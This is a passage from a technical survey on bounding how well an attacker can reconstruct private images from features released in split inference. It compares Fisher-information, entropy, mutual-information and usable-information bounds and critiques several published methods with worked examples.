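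In their 2023 paper, Maeng and colleagues removed the restriction with the van Trees inequality, which treats the input as a random draw from a distribution with density $\pi$. The inequality counts what the attacker knows in advance as a second source of information:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\nabla_x\log\pi(x)\,\nabla_x\log\pi(x)^{\top}\right] .$$

For Gaussian data, $S$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, so it is large when the inputs vary little and an attacker can guess them well without seeing the representation.

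The proof is short for an input with one value. Write $p(x,z)$ for the joint density of inputs and features. For any attack $\hat{x}(z)$, integration by parts gives

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[(\hat{x}(z)-x)\,\frac{\partial\log p(x,z)}{\partial x}\right] = \iint(\hat{x}(z)-x)\,\frac{\partial p(x,z)}{\partial x}\,dx\,dz = 1 .$$

The attack drops out here. Its reconstruction depends only on $z$, so its derivative with respect to $x$ is zero, and the answer is 1 for a crude decoder and a perfect one alike. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

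$$1 \le \mathbb{E}\!\left[(\hat{x}-x)^2\right]\cdot\left(\mathbb{E}[I(x)]+S\right),$$

since the second factor is the average squared derivative of $\log p(x,z)$, which splits into a part from the features and a part from the prior. In the example, the bound is $1/(1/4+1) = 0.8$, exactly the error of the attacker who divides by five.

For $d$ values, the 2023 bound is

$$\tfrac1d\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert^2 \ge \frac{d}{\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Tr}(I(x))]+\operatorname{Tr}(S)} .$$

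The expectation now covers inputs as well as noise because, for any single photograph, an attacker who always returns that photograph makes no error on it, whatever the features are. Like any average, the bound can hide a few badly exposed inputs. Maeng and colleagues suggest calculating dFIL for each input to find the more exposed ones. In their tests, images with simple shapes and strong colour contrast tended to have the highest values. These values depend on the private input, so the device should not reveal them. Guo and colleagues give the same warning about the corresponding values for training data. If the device sets its noise separately for each image, the noise level may also reveal something about the image, which the formula for $I(x)$ with a fixed $\sigma$ does not include.

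### First tests, and the price of the noise

The theorem needs a differentiable encoder, so Maeng and colleagues replaced the functions with sharp corners in ordinary networks with smooth ones. They first tested the bound on artificial Gaussian data with 784 values per input. The error of an unbiased search attack matched the older bound. A search that also used the data's distribution had an error below the older bound but above the new one. As the noise grew, the new bound levelled off at the variance of the data, which is the error of the best guess without the encoder's output.

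They then used dFIL to set the noise in a ResNet-18 classifier for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy without protection was 92.7%. With $1/\mathrm{dFIL}$ set to 10 and the network split in the middle, noise alone reduced accuracy to 22.1%. Adding a layer that compresses the features and a training penalty on encoders that need a lot of noise raised it to 91.4%. Splitting after the first layer gave only 74.4% accuracy, even with both additions.

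The prior term keeps the bound below the setting, so a setting of 10 doesn't guarantee a squared error of 10, which would be absurd for pixels between 0 and 1. It also doesn't guarantee that the picture's content is hidden. When Maeng and colleagues attacked noisy images with a diffusion model, one reconstruction at a setting of 49.5 showed a white car on a red background, like the original, though the car's design was quite different.

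### Two coordinates

The 2023 bound has a weakness that a very small case makes plain. Let the input have two independent coordinates, each Gaussian with variance 1. The encoder sends the first with noise of variance 0.001 and drops the second. Then

$$I = \begin{pmatrix}1000&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad S=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The best attacker knows the first coordinate almost exactly and can only guess 0 for the second, so the average error is about 0.50. But the 2023 bound is $2/(1000+2)$, or about 0.002. Judging by this bound alone, the encoder might hide almost nothing, although it hides the second coordinate completely.

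Hwang and colleagues instead use the matrix form of the van Trees inequality:

$$\tfrac1d\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert^2 \ge \tfrac1d\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\left(\mathbb{E}[I(x)]+S\right)^{-1}\right).$$

Here it gives $\tfrac12(1/1001+1)$, again about 0.50. The table shows how the two bounds change with the noise.

| Noise variance | 2023 bound | 2026 bound | Best-attack error |
|---|---|---|---|
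| 1 | 0.667 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 0.1 | 0.167 | 0.545 | 0.545 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The older formula adds up the information in all directions before inverting, so one well-measured direction can make the bound small even if the others are poorly measured. The newer formula inverts before adding. In terms of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\mathbb{E}[I(x)]+S$, the older bound is the reciprocal of their average and the newer bound is the average of their reciprocals. The newer bound is never smaller, and the two are equal only if all the eigenvalues are equal.

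The matrix form of the bound already existed. Guo and colleagues had the full inverse matrix in their theorem and simplified it to a trace only at the end. *Bayesian Cramér-Rao Bound Estimation with Score-Based Models* (Crafts, Zhang and Zhao, 2023) used the matrix form for estimation problems in general. Keeping the full matrix matters a great deal for released features, because a compressing encoder mostly discards directions.

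### Encoders that add no noise

Many proposed defences are deterministic. As $\sigma$ shrinks to zero, the 2023 bound does too, and the matrix bound is no longer defined because the Fisher information becomes infinite. Hwang and colleagues therefore derive a separate bound from the directions in which changing the input never changes the features. Let $G(x) = J(x)^{\top}J(x)$, and let the columns of $U$ be perpendicular unit vectors spanning the *null space* of $\mathbb{E}[G]$, the set of directions that this average matrix maps to zero. Then

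$$\tfrac1d\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert^2 \ge \tfrac1d\operatorname{Tr}\!\left((U^{\top}SU)^{-1}\right).$$

In the two-coordinate case without noise, $U$ points along the second coordinate and the bound of 0.5 is exact. Dropping a direction improves privacy most when the input's value along it is hard to predict from the prior, since an attacker can guess a predictable value without the features.

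The noise-free bound is above zero only if the encoder drops the same direction for every input. Suppose the encoder sends only $x_1^2+x_2^2$, the squared distance of the input from the origin. The attacker then knows the input's distance but not its direction, so the best reconstruction is still $(0,0)$, with the same error as a guess made without the encoder's output. The noise-free bound is nevertheless zero. At each point, the encoder drops the direction along the circle, but that direction differs from point to point, so averaging $G$ over all of them leaves no direction with a value of zero.

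Real networks seldom ignore a direction completely, so Hwang and colleagues treat a direction as dropped if its eigenvalue is below a fraction $\tau$ of the largest. With $\tau = 0$, the bounds always held but were very loose. With $\tau = 10^{-2}$, some attacks had errors below the lower bound. They chose $\tau = 10^{-4}$, which gave the tightest bounds that no attack violated.

The bound is guaranteed to hold for every attacker only when the threshold $\tau$ is zero. Suppose an encoder sends $x_1$ and $0.005\,x_2$ without noise. An attacker can recover $x_2$ exactly by dividing the second feature by 0.005. But the second eigenvalue is 0.000025 of the first, so with $\tau = 10^{-4}$ the calculation treats the second coordinate as dropped and reports a bound of 0.5 when the true best error is zero. Hwang and colleagues justify the threshold by noise in estimating $\mathbb{E}[G]$ from a sample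 of images. By their own proof, however, a direction that the encoder really ignores contributes exactly zero for every image. Apart from rounding errors, a small eigenvalue therefore means that the features carry weak information that a better attacker might use. Adding a little noise on purpose is probably the better solution, because the bound for noisy features weights weak directions correctly without a threshold.

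### A bound on LPIPS

Deng, Lu and Duan (2025), in *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis*, object that Fisher-based measures consider only mean squared error, and convert Fisher information into an entropy measure instead. Hwang and colleagues extend the bound itself to any squared distance between the outputs of a smooth function $\Psi$, which includes LPIPS, the perceptual distance introduced earlier. For an encoder without noise,

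$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\Psi(\hat{x})-\Psi(x)\rVert^2 \ge \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}\lVert J_\Psi P\rVert_F^2\right)^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert \Delta_P\Psi + J_\Psi P\,\nabla_x\log\pi(x)\rVert^2} .$$

The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a change that lies in the dropped directions, and $J_\Psi$ is the Jacobian of $\Psi$. The term $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries, and $\Delta_P\Psi$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $\Psi$ along the dropped directions. The numerator is large when the distance is sensitive to what the encoder discards.

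In the earlier two-coordinate example, with the second coordinate dropped and no noise, the bound is 9 if $\Psi$ triples the second coordinate and 1 if it triples the first. Both values are exact, and they differ only because the distance in the first case puts more weight on the coordinate the encoder drops. The bound for noisy features adds a similar term for the directions the encoder keeps, and that term shrinks with the noise.

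LPIPS normally uses a network with sharp-cornered functions, which have no usable second derivatives, so Hwang and colleagues replaced these with smooth ones. Strictly speaking, the bound applies only to this altered LPIPS, although they found that its scores were not significantly different from those of the original.

### Estimating what the attacker already knows

An evaluator can compute $S$ from a formula for Gaussian data but has to estimate it for photographs. Photographs also don't have a smooth density, because they occupy a thin, irregular part of the space of possible pixel values, and the density changes abruptly at the edges of that part. Both papers on feature bounds therefore add Gaussian noise to the images themselves. This *smoothing* is separate from the noise on the features.

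Maeng and colleagues trained a network to estimate $\nabla_x\log\pi(x)$, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. Hwang and colleagues get it from a public diffusion model, which has already learned to predict the noise in a noisy image. If $\hat\varepsilon(x)$ is the predicted noise, scaled to unit variance, and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the smoothing, then

$$\nabla_x\log\pi(x) \approx -\frac{\hat\varepsilon(x)}{\sigma_s} .$$

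The formula makes sense because removing the predicted noise makes the picture more likely. Averaging the products of these vectors over the training images gives $S$.

Maeng and colleagues caution that underestimating $S$ understates the attacker's prior knowledge and makes the bound too high. The true $S$ is always at least as large as the inverse of the data's covariance matrix $\Sigma$, so every eigenvalue of $\Sigma^{1/2}S\Sigma^{1/2}$ should be at least 1. With the diffusion model, some eigenvalues still fell below 1, though less often and by less than with the earlier method. An estimate that passes this check could still be too small, since the true $S$ can be well above this minimum.

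Crafts and colleagues note that, in theory, any amount of smoothing fixes the behaviour at the edges of a differentiable density, but in practice a small amount was not enough. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the 2023 bound held on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with smoothing of 0.25, but an attack on CIFAR-10 broke it when smoothing was reduced to 0.01. Maeng and colleagues suspect that the estimate of $S$ fails when the density changes too quickly.

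For a given bound, heavier smoothing weakens the guarantee for the clean photograph. The $x$ in the bound is the smoothed image, so an attacker who recovers the clean photograph perfectly still has an error of $\sigma_s^2$ against the smoothed one. With smoothing of 0.1, as in the 2026 tests, a bound below 0.01 is therefore compatible with perfect recovery of the clean photograph. With smoothing of 0.25, this is true of any bound below 0.0625. If the bound on the smoothed image is $B$, the triangle inequality gives a root-mean-square error of at least $\sqrt{B}-\sigma_s$ on the clean one, so a bound of 0.04 with smoothing of 0.1 guarantees a root-mean-square error of at least 0.1. The theorem assumes that the device encodes smoothed images, so it does not directly cover a camera that encodes clean ones.

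### Where the bounds are tight

Hwang and colleagues began with linear encoders, which multiply the image by a fixed matrix, and varied how many numbers the encoder sends. On artificial Gaussian data, the best attack is known exactly, and its error equaled the bound. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked with a search guided by a diffusion model and a trained decoder. The squared-error bounds held throughout and were reasonably close to the attacks' errors in most cases. The bounds rose sharply once the encoder sent fewer numbers than the image has pixel values, whereas the 2023 bound stayed near zero.

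In a second test, the encoder sent as many numbers as there were pixel values but transmitted some directions much more weakly than others. The two bounds agreed when all directions were equally strong. As the differences grew, the new bound rose with the attacks' error while the old one stayed the same. On natural images, even the new bound was well below the attacks' error when the differences were large.

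The results for neural-network encoders were less satisfying. The squared-error bounds held, and they were fairly tight for networks split early, especially those with random weights. For trained networks split in the middle or late, the attacks' error was often far above the bound. Either the bound misses some of the protection that depth provides, as in the example of the circle, or the attacks were too weak. It is unclear which, because the researchers ran only the search attack on these encoders, as training a decoder for each one would have taken too long. Each plotted result for natural images is also an average over only 16 inputs.

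The noise-free bounds were looser still, because they count no error in directions that the encoder transmits faintly. The LPIPS bounds also held but were the least informative. For linear encoders, they barely changed as the encoder sent fewer numbers, even though the reconstructions got visibly worse. Hwang and colleagues divide the directions into two groups, kept and dropped, and think a finer division might help.

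A defender can safely rely on a loose bound, but it is a poor basis for choosing between designs. An encoder with a bound of 0.02 may still be harder to invert than one with a bound of 0.03.

### The ratio to ceiling

A bound on squared error needs a baseline as much as a measured error does. Hwang and colleagues compare it with its *ceiling*, the value the same bound would have if the features carried no information:

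$$\mathrm{RTC} = \ln\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(S^{-1})}{\operatorname{Tr}\!\left((\mathbb{E}[I(x)]+S)^{-1}\right)} .$$

A *ratio to ceiling* (RTC) of 0 means the features don't lower the bound. In the two-coordinate case with noise of variance 0.001, the ceiling is 1 and the bound is 0.50, so the RTC is 0.69.

On CIFAR-10, reconstructions with an RTC below 0.01 showed little that was meaningful. Some MNIST digits were still readable at 0.005, because the label alone is enough to draw a typical 7 or 0. Hwang and colleagues conclude that each dataset needs its own threshold, found by experiment.

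Even a threshold that suits the dataset can miss a serious leak. Suppose all pixels are independent, Gaussian and equally uncertain, and an encoder releases the exact values of only the 1% of pixels that contain a number plate. The bound is then 99% of its ceiling and the RTC is 0.01, about the level at which the CIFAR-10 reconstructions stopped being informative.

Sensitive attributes can leak even more easily. For example, a blood measurement might cluster around 1 in people with a certain illness and around −1 in everyone else, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group and equal numbers in both. The prior information $S$ is about 100, because the value is almost fixed within each group. If the device releases the measurement with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the Fisher information is only 4, and the bound falls from 0.0100 to 0.0096, an RTC of 0.04. But an attacker who checks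 whether the released number is positive identifies the illness correctly about 97.5% of the time. Guessing 1 or −1 according to the sign reduces the squared error to about 0.11, compared with 1.01 for the best guess without the feature.

The theorem still holds here, since 0.11 is well above 0.0096. But for data in tight clusters the ceiling is far below the error of an actual guess, so the RTC barely changes when the attacker learns the cluster. An evaluator should therefore report the error of the best guess alongside the ceiling. Maeng and colleagues don't claim that a high reconstruction error prevents attribute inference. A designer who needs to hide the illness has to bound the attacker's accuracy in guessing it.

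## Measures based on entropy and mutual information

Fisher information describes how the features respond to small changes in the input, so it can miss a leak that reveals only which group the input belongs to. Mutual information counts both kinds of leak. For the blood measurement in the previous section, the ratio to ceiling was only 0.04, but the mutual information between the true value and the released one was about 0.9 bits, nearly the one bit needed to state the diagnosis. No attacker can extract more information than the features contain, so a limit on mutual information applies to every attacker. That limit is harder to turn into a useful statement about reconstruction.

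### Uncertainty in bits

The *entropy* of an unknown value is roughly the average number of yes-or-no questions someone needs to identify it. If $X$ takes the value $a$ with probability $p(a)$, then

$$H(X) = -\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a) .$$

A pixel that is equally likely to have any of 256 values has an entropy of 8 bits. *Conditional entropy*, $H(X\mid Z)$, is the average uncertainty that remains after someone has seen the features. *Mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty:

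$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X\mid Z) .$$

If the features reveal only whether the pixel is in the lighter or darker half of the scale, 7 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 1 bit. Processing the features can't add information about the input, so $I(X;A(Z)) \le I(X;Z)$ for every attack $A$. This is called the data-processing inequality.

For continuous quantities, the sum becomes an integral, $h(X) = -\int p(x)\ln p(x)\,dx$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. A Gaussian with variance $v$ has $h = \tfrac12\ln(2\pi e v)$. Unlike the entropy of a pixel with 256 possible values, $h$ can be negative, and it falls to minus infinity as the variance shrinks to zero.

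### From entropy to squared error

Among all distributions with a given covariance matrix, the Gaussian has the highest entropy. Let $C(z)$ be the covariance of the input for someone who has seen the features $z$. For an input with $d$ values,

$$h(X\mid Z=z) \le \tfrac12\ln\!\left((2\pi e)^d\det C(z)\right) \le \tfrac d2\ln\!\left(2\pi e\,\tfrac1d\operatorname{Tr}C(z)\right).$$

The second step holds because the determinant is the product of the eigenvalues and the trace is their sum, and a geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary mean. The best attacker returns the conditional mean, which has an error of $\tfrac1d\operatorname{Tr}C(z)$ per value. Averaging over $z$ and rearranging gives a bound for every attacker:

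$$\tfrac1d\,\mathbb{E}\lVert\hat{x}-x\rVert^2 \ge \frac{1}{2\pi e}\exp\!\left(\frac{2h(X\mid Z)}{d}\right).$$

The bound is exact if the remaining uncertainty is Gaussian, equally large in every direction and the same for all features. Otherwise it can be far too low.

In the earlier example of two independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, the encoder sends the first with noise of variance 0.001 and drops the second. After the attacker sees the encoder's output, the coordinates have remaining variances of about 0.001 and 1. The entropy bound is the geometric mean of these variances, about 0.03, while the error of the best attack is their ordinary average, 0.50. If the encoder sends the first coordinate exactly, the bound falls to zero, although the attacker still knows nothing about the second.

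This weakness comes from adding all the information into one total. The encoder in the example reveals about 5 bits. Another encoder could divide the same 5 bits equally between the coordinates, leaving a variance of 0.03 in each and a best-attack error of 0.03. Any bound that depends only on the data and the total must also hold for the second encoder, so it can't exceed 0.03 for the first.

The total number of bits leaked doesn't show what the information is about. An attacker needs only 33 bits to single out one person among 8 billion, but for a small colour photograph with 3,072 pixel values, a leak of 33 bits reduces the lower bound on mean squared reconstruction error by only 1.5%.

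### Training an encoder to keep conditional entropy high

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, proved the bound for split inference and built a training method on it. The entropy of the inputs is fixed, so an encoder that minimises $I(X;Z)$ maximises the conditional entropy. Their device adds Gaussian noise with covariance $\Sigma_p$ to the features. They sort the noise-free features into $k$ clusters, where cluster $i$ contains a share $\pi_i$ of the inputs and has covariance $\Sigma_i$. Then

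$$I(X;Z) \le \sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i\left(-\ln\pi_i + \tfrac12\ln\frac{\det(\Sigma_i+\Sigma_p)}{\det\Sigma_p}\right).$$

The first term limits what the features reveal about which cluster an input belongs to. The second term limits what they reveal about the input's position within its cluster, and this term is small if the noise is larger than the cluster. Training therefore makes each cluster tighter. The server can still tell the clusters apart, which is usually enough to classify the image.

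Xia and colleagues assume that the features follow a mixture of Gaussians. The inequality holds without this assumption, because a Gaussian has the most entropy of any distribution with the same covariance, but it does require accurate values of $\pi_i$ and $\Sigma_i$. A more serious problem is that nobody can calculate the entropy of the inputs when they are photographs, so the researchers replaced it with a chosen constant. Their measure can therefore rank encoders but can't give a number that every attacker's MSE must exceed.

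They tested the ranking by training CIFAR-10 classifiers with noise variances from 0.01 to 0.3. A decoder's error rose roughly exponentially with the estimated conditional entropy, which is consistent with the formula. They then added their training method to seven existing defences and attacked each version with a decoder and a generative network. In both attacks, the attacker had access to the encoder and its training images.

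On CIFAR-10, the decoder's average MSE on new images rose from 0.0179 to 0.0200, while classification accuracy stayed at 88.9%. On FaceScrub's face images, the MSE rose from 0.0079 to 0.0111, again without loss of accuracy. Xia and colleagues report average gains of 12.9% to 48.2%. In grey levels out of 255, the typical error grew from 34 to 36 on CIFAR-10 and from 23 to 27 on FaceScrub, an increase few viewers would notice.

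The method barely reduces accuracy, so even a small gain may be worth having. But the decoder had only about 0.7 million parameters, and a larger one might narrow the difference. When the researchers added the method to a defence that combines noise with adversarial training on CIFAR-100, the decoder's PSNR rose from 15.57 to 16.27 dB, which indicates more accurate reconstruction, although its SSIM fell.

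### Fisher-approximated Shannon information

Deng and colleagues start from Fisher information, so they don't need to estimate the entropy of photographs. They define leakage as $-H(\hat X\mid X)$, the certainty of the *reconstruction* given the input, whereas the entropy bound uses the uncertainty of the input given the features. Under their definition, leakage is as large as possible for an attacker who learns nothing and always returns the same grey square, because that reconstruction is perfectly certain.

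The definition makes sense only for unbiased attackers, and Deng and colleagues restrict their analysis to them. The Cramér–Rao inequality then gives the smallest possible covariance of the reconstruction. They take the entropy of a Gaussian with that covariance and divide by the number of input values, which gives

$$\mathrm{FSInfo} = \frac{1}{2d}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\det I(x)\right] - \tfrac12\ln(2\pi e),$$

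where $I(x)$ is the Fisher information matrix. A lower value means less leakage. The matching bound on MSE is $e^{-2\,\mathrm{FSInfo}}/(2\pi e)$. For a single input, this is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the matrix's eigenvalues, while the older bound, $1/\mathrm{dFIL}$, is 1 divided by their ordinary mean. Despite its name, FSInfo is therefore another summary of Fisher information and not an estimate of the mutual information between input and features.

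In the two-coordinate case, one eigenvalue is zero, so FSInfo is minus infinity, which would mean no leakage at all, even though the attacker knows the first coordinate almost exactly. The same happens with any encoder that ignores a direction for some inputs. In practice, Deng and colleagues shrink the images first and keep only the diagonal of the matrix, which makes the calculation much faster and often avoids a zero determinant.

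FSInfo worked well for comparing split points. On CIFAR-10, its correlation with a decoder's MSE had a magnitude of 0.99 for both a small image classifier and ResNet-18, higher than that of $1/\mathrm{dFIL}$ or an estimate of mutual information. Each correlation was based on only four split points and one kind of attack. The researchers also found that wider layers leaked more, and that FSInfo fell early in training and then rose again.

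*InfoDecom* uses a target value of FSInfo to set the noise, and describes this as a theoretical guarantee. The table compares the error that each target implies for unbiased attackers with the error of an actual decoder on CIFAR-10.

| Target FSInfo | Implied bound on MSE | Decoder's MSE | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.16 | 0.084 | 73.6% |
| −1 | 0.43 | 0.084 | 73.3% |
| −1.5 | 1.18 | 0.087 | 71.6% |
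| −2 | 3.20 | 0.088 | 68.7% |

The decoder's MSE is below the bound in every row. This doesn't contradict the Cramér–Rao inequality, because a trained decoder is biased. The last two bounds can't hold against all attackers, because pixel values run from −1 to 1 and guessing 0 everywhere gives an MSE of at most 1. The noise also had little effect on the attack. When the designers removed it from the version with a target of −1, the decoder's MSE fell only from 0.084 to 0.083.

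### An information budget for any representation

Bourne and Allison published a framework in October 2026 that gives an actual number and covers biased attackers. It uses rate–distortion theory, which studies how accurately someone can describe a random quantity with a limited number of bits. Write $\Psi(x)$ for the representation in which the analyst chooses to measure error, and $m$ for its number of values. Let $\gamma$ be an upper limit on the number of bits that an attacker can learn about the record. Every reconstruction $\hat\psi$ of the representation then satisfies

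$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\Psi(x)-\hat\psi\rVert^2 \ge \frac{m}{2\pi e}\,2^{\,2(h(\Psi(x)+W)-\gamma)/m} - ms^2 ,$$

with the entropy $h$ in bits. The bound rises with the uncertainty already present in the data and falls with the information budget.

The term $W$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$. Stored pixels have only finitely many possible values, so their continuous entropy is minus infinity unless the analyst adds noise. This noise exists only in the calculation, and subtracting $ms^2$ removes exactly what it adds to the error. The result therefore applies to the clean image, whereas the Fisher bounds apply to a smoothed one. The representation doesn't need to be differentiable, so the bound covers ordinary LPIPS, not only a version with smoother functions.

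The formula is weak for a whole photograph because neighbouring pixels can be predicted from one another, so the entropy per pixel is low. Bourne and Allison therefore rotate the representation, cut it into small blocks and bound the error in each. But the bound for each block has to allow for the possibility that all $\gamma$ bits concern that block. Allowing for 32 bits roughly halves the bound for a block of 64 values, but would lower it by only about 1.4% for 3,072 values taken together. The researchers identify counting the same bits in every block as the main cause of looseness in their results.

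They report the bound as the attacker's root-mean-square error divided by that of the best guess made without the model. This is the square root of the error ratio used earlier. They tested it on classifiers trained with differentially private gradient descent, which limits each example's influence on training and adds noise. On celebrity faces with a privacy budget $\varepsilon$ of 16, which is fairly weak protection, the ratio was at least 0.513 for pixels and 0.588 for LPIPS. The model's accuracy was 96.1%, about one percentage point below an unprotected model's. With the stronger setting $\varepsilon = 8$, the lower bound on the pixel ratio ranged from 0.68 to 0.75 across four datasets.

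A ratio of 0.513 does not rule out an attacker who recovers 74% of the variance. The guarantee is modest and applies only to the average record. The entropy estimate is more trustworthy than the estimates of prior knowledge in the Fisher bounds, because it comes with 95% confidence and tends to be too low, which makes the bound lower and therefore safer.

Bourne and Allison prove their limit on $\gamma$ only for this kind of training, where they calculate it from the amount of noise and how often training uses each example. The step from $\gamma$ to reconstruction error doesn't depend on the training method. To apply it to released features, a designer would need an upper limit on $I(X;Z)$ for the encoder. If a device sends a message of $b$ bits, $b$ is such a limit. If it sends $k$ features whose squares add up to $P$ on average, and adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to each, the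 standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel gives

$$I(X;Z) \le \frac k2\log_2\!\left(1+\frac{P}{k\sigma^2}\right).$$

With 1,000 features and noise as strong as the features, the limit is 500 bits. For blocks of 64 values, a budget of 500 bits lowers the main term of the bound by a factor of about 50,000, which makes the bound useless. A useful bound would require much more noise, far fewer features or a better way of dividing the budget among the blocks. An encoder that sends exact, unrounded features generally has no finite budget.

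### Estimates that read too low

Because such limits are loose, researchers often estimate mutual information from samples. They train a network $T$, called a critic, to give high scores to inputs paired with their own features and low scores to mismatched pairs. For any critic,

$$L_T = \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T(x,z)] - \ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\!\left[e^{T(x,z)}\right] \le I(X;Z) .$$

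This kind of estimate is called variational because training varies the critic to make $L_T$ as large as possible. Politis and Pappas point out that the inequality gives a lower bound on the leak, whereas a privacy claim needs an upper bound. A high value proves a leak, but a value near zero does not rule one out. In their example, the input is one of 256 equally likely symbols and the system releases the symbol itself. A critic that scores every pair 0 gives $L_T = 0$ even though all 8 bits leak, so a weak critic can be as misleading as a weak decoder.

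Stronger critics are unreliable when the leak is large. In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), Poole, Ozair and colleagues found that the existing lower bounds had either high bias or high variance when the mutual information was large. One popular estimator can't give a value above the logarithm of the batch size, which is about 10 bits for a batch of 1,000 examples.

McAllester (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that if a lower bound on mutual information holds with high confidence for every distribution, it can grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. Squaring the number of samples would therefore only about double the largest leak that such a method could certify, while a photograph can easily leak thousands of bits.

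A defender needs an upper bound instead. One called CLUB compares how probable the features are for their own input and for a randomly chosen one. If the device adds Gaussian noise of known variance, the formula simplifies to

$$I(X;Z) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

in nats, where $x$ and $x'$ are two independent inputs. *InfoDecom* cites CLUB as the inspiration for one of its training losses, but that loss contains only the squared distance and leaves out the noise. An encoder can reduce it a hundredfold by dividing every feature by ten. The defence's formula for the noise then divides the noise by ten as well, so the attacker loses nothing. The loss may still improve the encoder in other ways, but a low value is not evidence of a small leak.

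### Information that an attacker can use

Mutual information can also make features look more exposed than they are in practice, because it allows for attackers with unlimited computing power. Encrypted images raised the same problem for the best-attack error. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed measuring information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that someone could actually use. For an attacker who predicts $x$ from $z$, the definitions are

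$$H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid Z) = \inf_{q\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln q(x\mid z)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to X) = H_{\mathcal V}(X) - H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid Z) .$$

Here $q(x\mid z)$ is the probability that a predictor gives to the true input, and $H_{\mathcal V}(X)$ is the corresponding score of the best predictor that ignores the features. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. Otherwise it depends on which variable is predicted from the other. For example, a camera can easily compute features from an image, but computing the image from the features may be much harder.

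Computation can increase usable information, although by the data-processing inequality it cannot increase mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with a known public key. With unlimited computing power, anyone could work out the plain text, so both versions have the same mutual information with the text's topic. An ordinary language program can predict the topic only from the plain text, so decryption increases the information that the program can use. In a practical example, a convolutional decoder could make little use of the shuffled image tokens described earlier until Leggio and colleagues put them back in order.

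Usable information may therefore stay low only until someone writes a suitable preprocessing step. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise describes how, for representations in general, a highly nonlinear encoding can have high total information but low usable information.

The ordinary reconstruction test turns out to be a special case. Suppose each predictor in $\mathcal V$ is a Gaussian with variance $\tfrac12$ centred on the output of a decoder $A$. Then $-\ln q(x\mid z)$ is the squared error plus a constant, and

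$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to X) = \mathbb{E}\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2 - \inf_A\mathbb{E}\lVert x-A(z)\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mu$ is the average input. Xu and colleagues prove this for linear decoders, and the same calculation works for any set of decoders that includes the constant ones. Dividing by the total variance gives 1 minus the error ratio of the best decoder in the set. An evaluator who trains a decoder and reports its error ratio has therefore already estimated usable information for that decoder's design. The theory makes the choice of attacker explicit, but the evaluator still has to make it.

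Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information. If $\mathcal V$ is not too rich and the log-probabilities are bounded, the error of an estimate from $N$ examples shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. This guarantee addresses the shortage of training data described in the section on building attackers, but it assumes that training finds the best predictor in $\mathcal V$ and doesn't cover predictors outside $\mathcal V$. Adding predictors can lower $H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid Z)$ but never raise it, so an attacker with a larger set may predict the input much better.

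A conditional version measures what the features add for someone who already knows another quantity. An evaluator could use the task's answer as that quantity, for example to separate a handwritten digit's label from the details of one person's handwriting.

Cryptographers usually take $\mathcal V$ to be all programs that finish in a reasonable time. They can't train every such program, so they argue that any program that extracts the secret could also be used to solve a mathematical problem they believe to be hard. Designers of feature encoders rarely have such an argument, so they have to test privacy against the decoders they can train.

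## Differential privacy and related guarantees for released features

A device can limit what any attacker learns from the features it releases by adding random noise to them, without relying on a mathematical problem being hard to solve. Differential privacy is the best-known way to state such a limit. It works well for statistics and models that draw on many people's records, but less well for the features of a single photograph.

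### Any two inputs

Write $M(x)$ for the features after the device has added noise. The device satisfies *local differential privacy* with parameter $\varepsilon$ if, for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[M(x)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')\in S] .$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0, a living room and a car park produce features with the same distribution. If it is 1, no output is more than about 2.7 times as likely for one as for the other. A common looser version adds a small constant $\delta$ to the right-hand side, which allows for rare failures.

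The inequality still holds however an attacker processes the features. *Differentially Private Representation for NLP* (2020), which adds noise to text representations, notes that even the most sophisticated attacker can't increase the privacy loss. In its tests, a classifier trained to predict private attributes from the noisy representations did about as well as always guessing the most common value.

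Developers more often apply differential privacy to training. The inequality then compares two datasets that differ in one person's record, and the output is the trained model. Hiding one record among many takes little noise. If 10,000 people each contribute a number between 0 and 1, changing one number moves the average by at most 0.0001. Someone who sends only their own number has to add 10,000 times as much noise to get the same $\varepsilon$.

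A privacy guarantee for training records also doesn't cover the features that the finished model computes from a new photograph. *Power Mechanism* (2025), which proposes a way to protect released embeddings, notes that the private training algorithm DP-ADAM gives a theoretical guarantee for the model's weights but not for its activations.

### Guessing among known candidates

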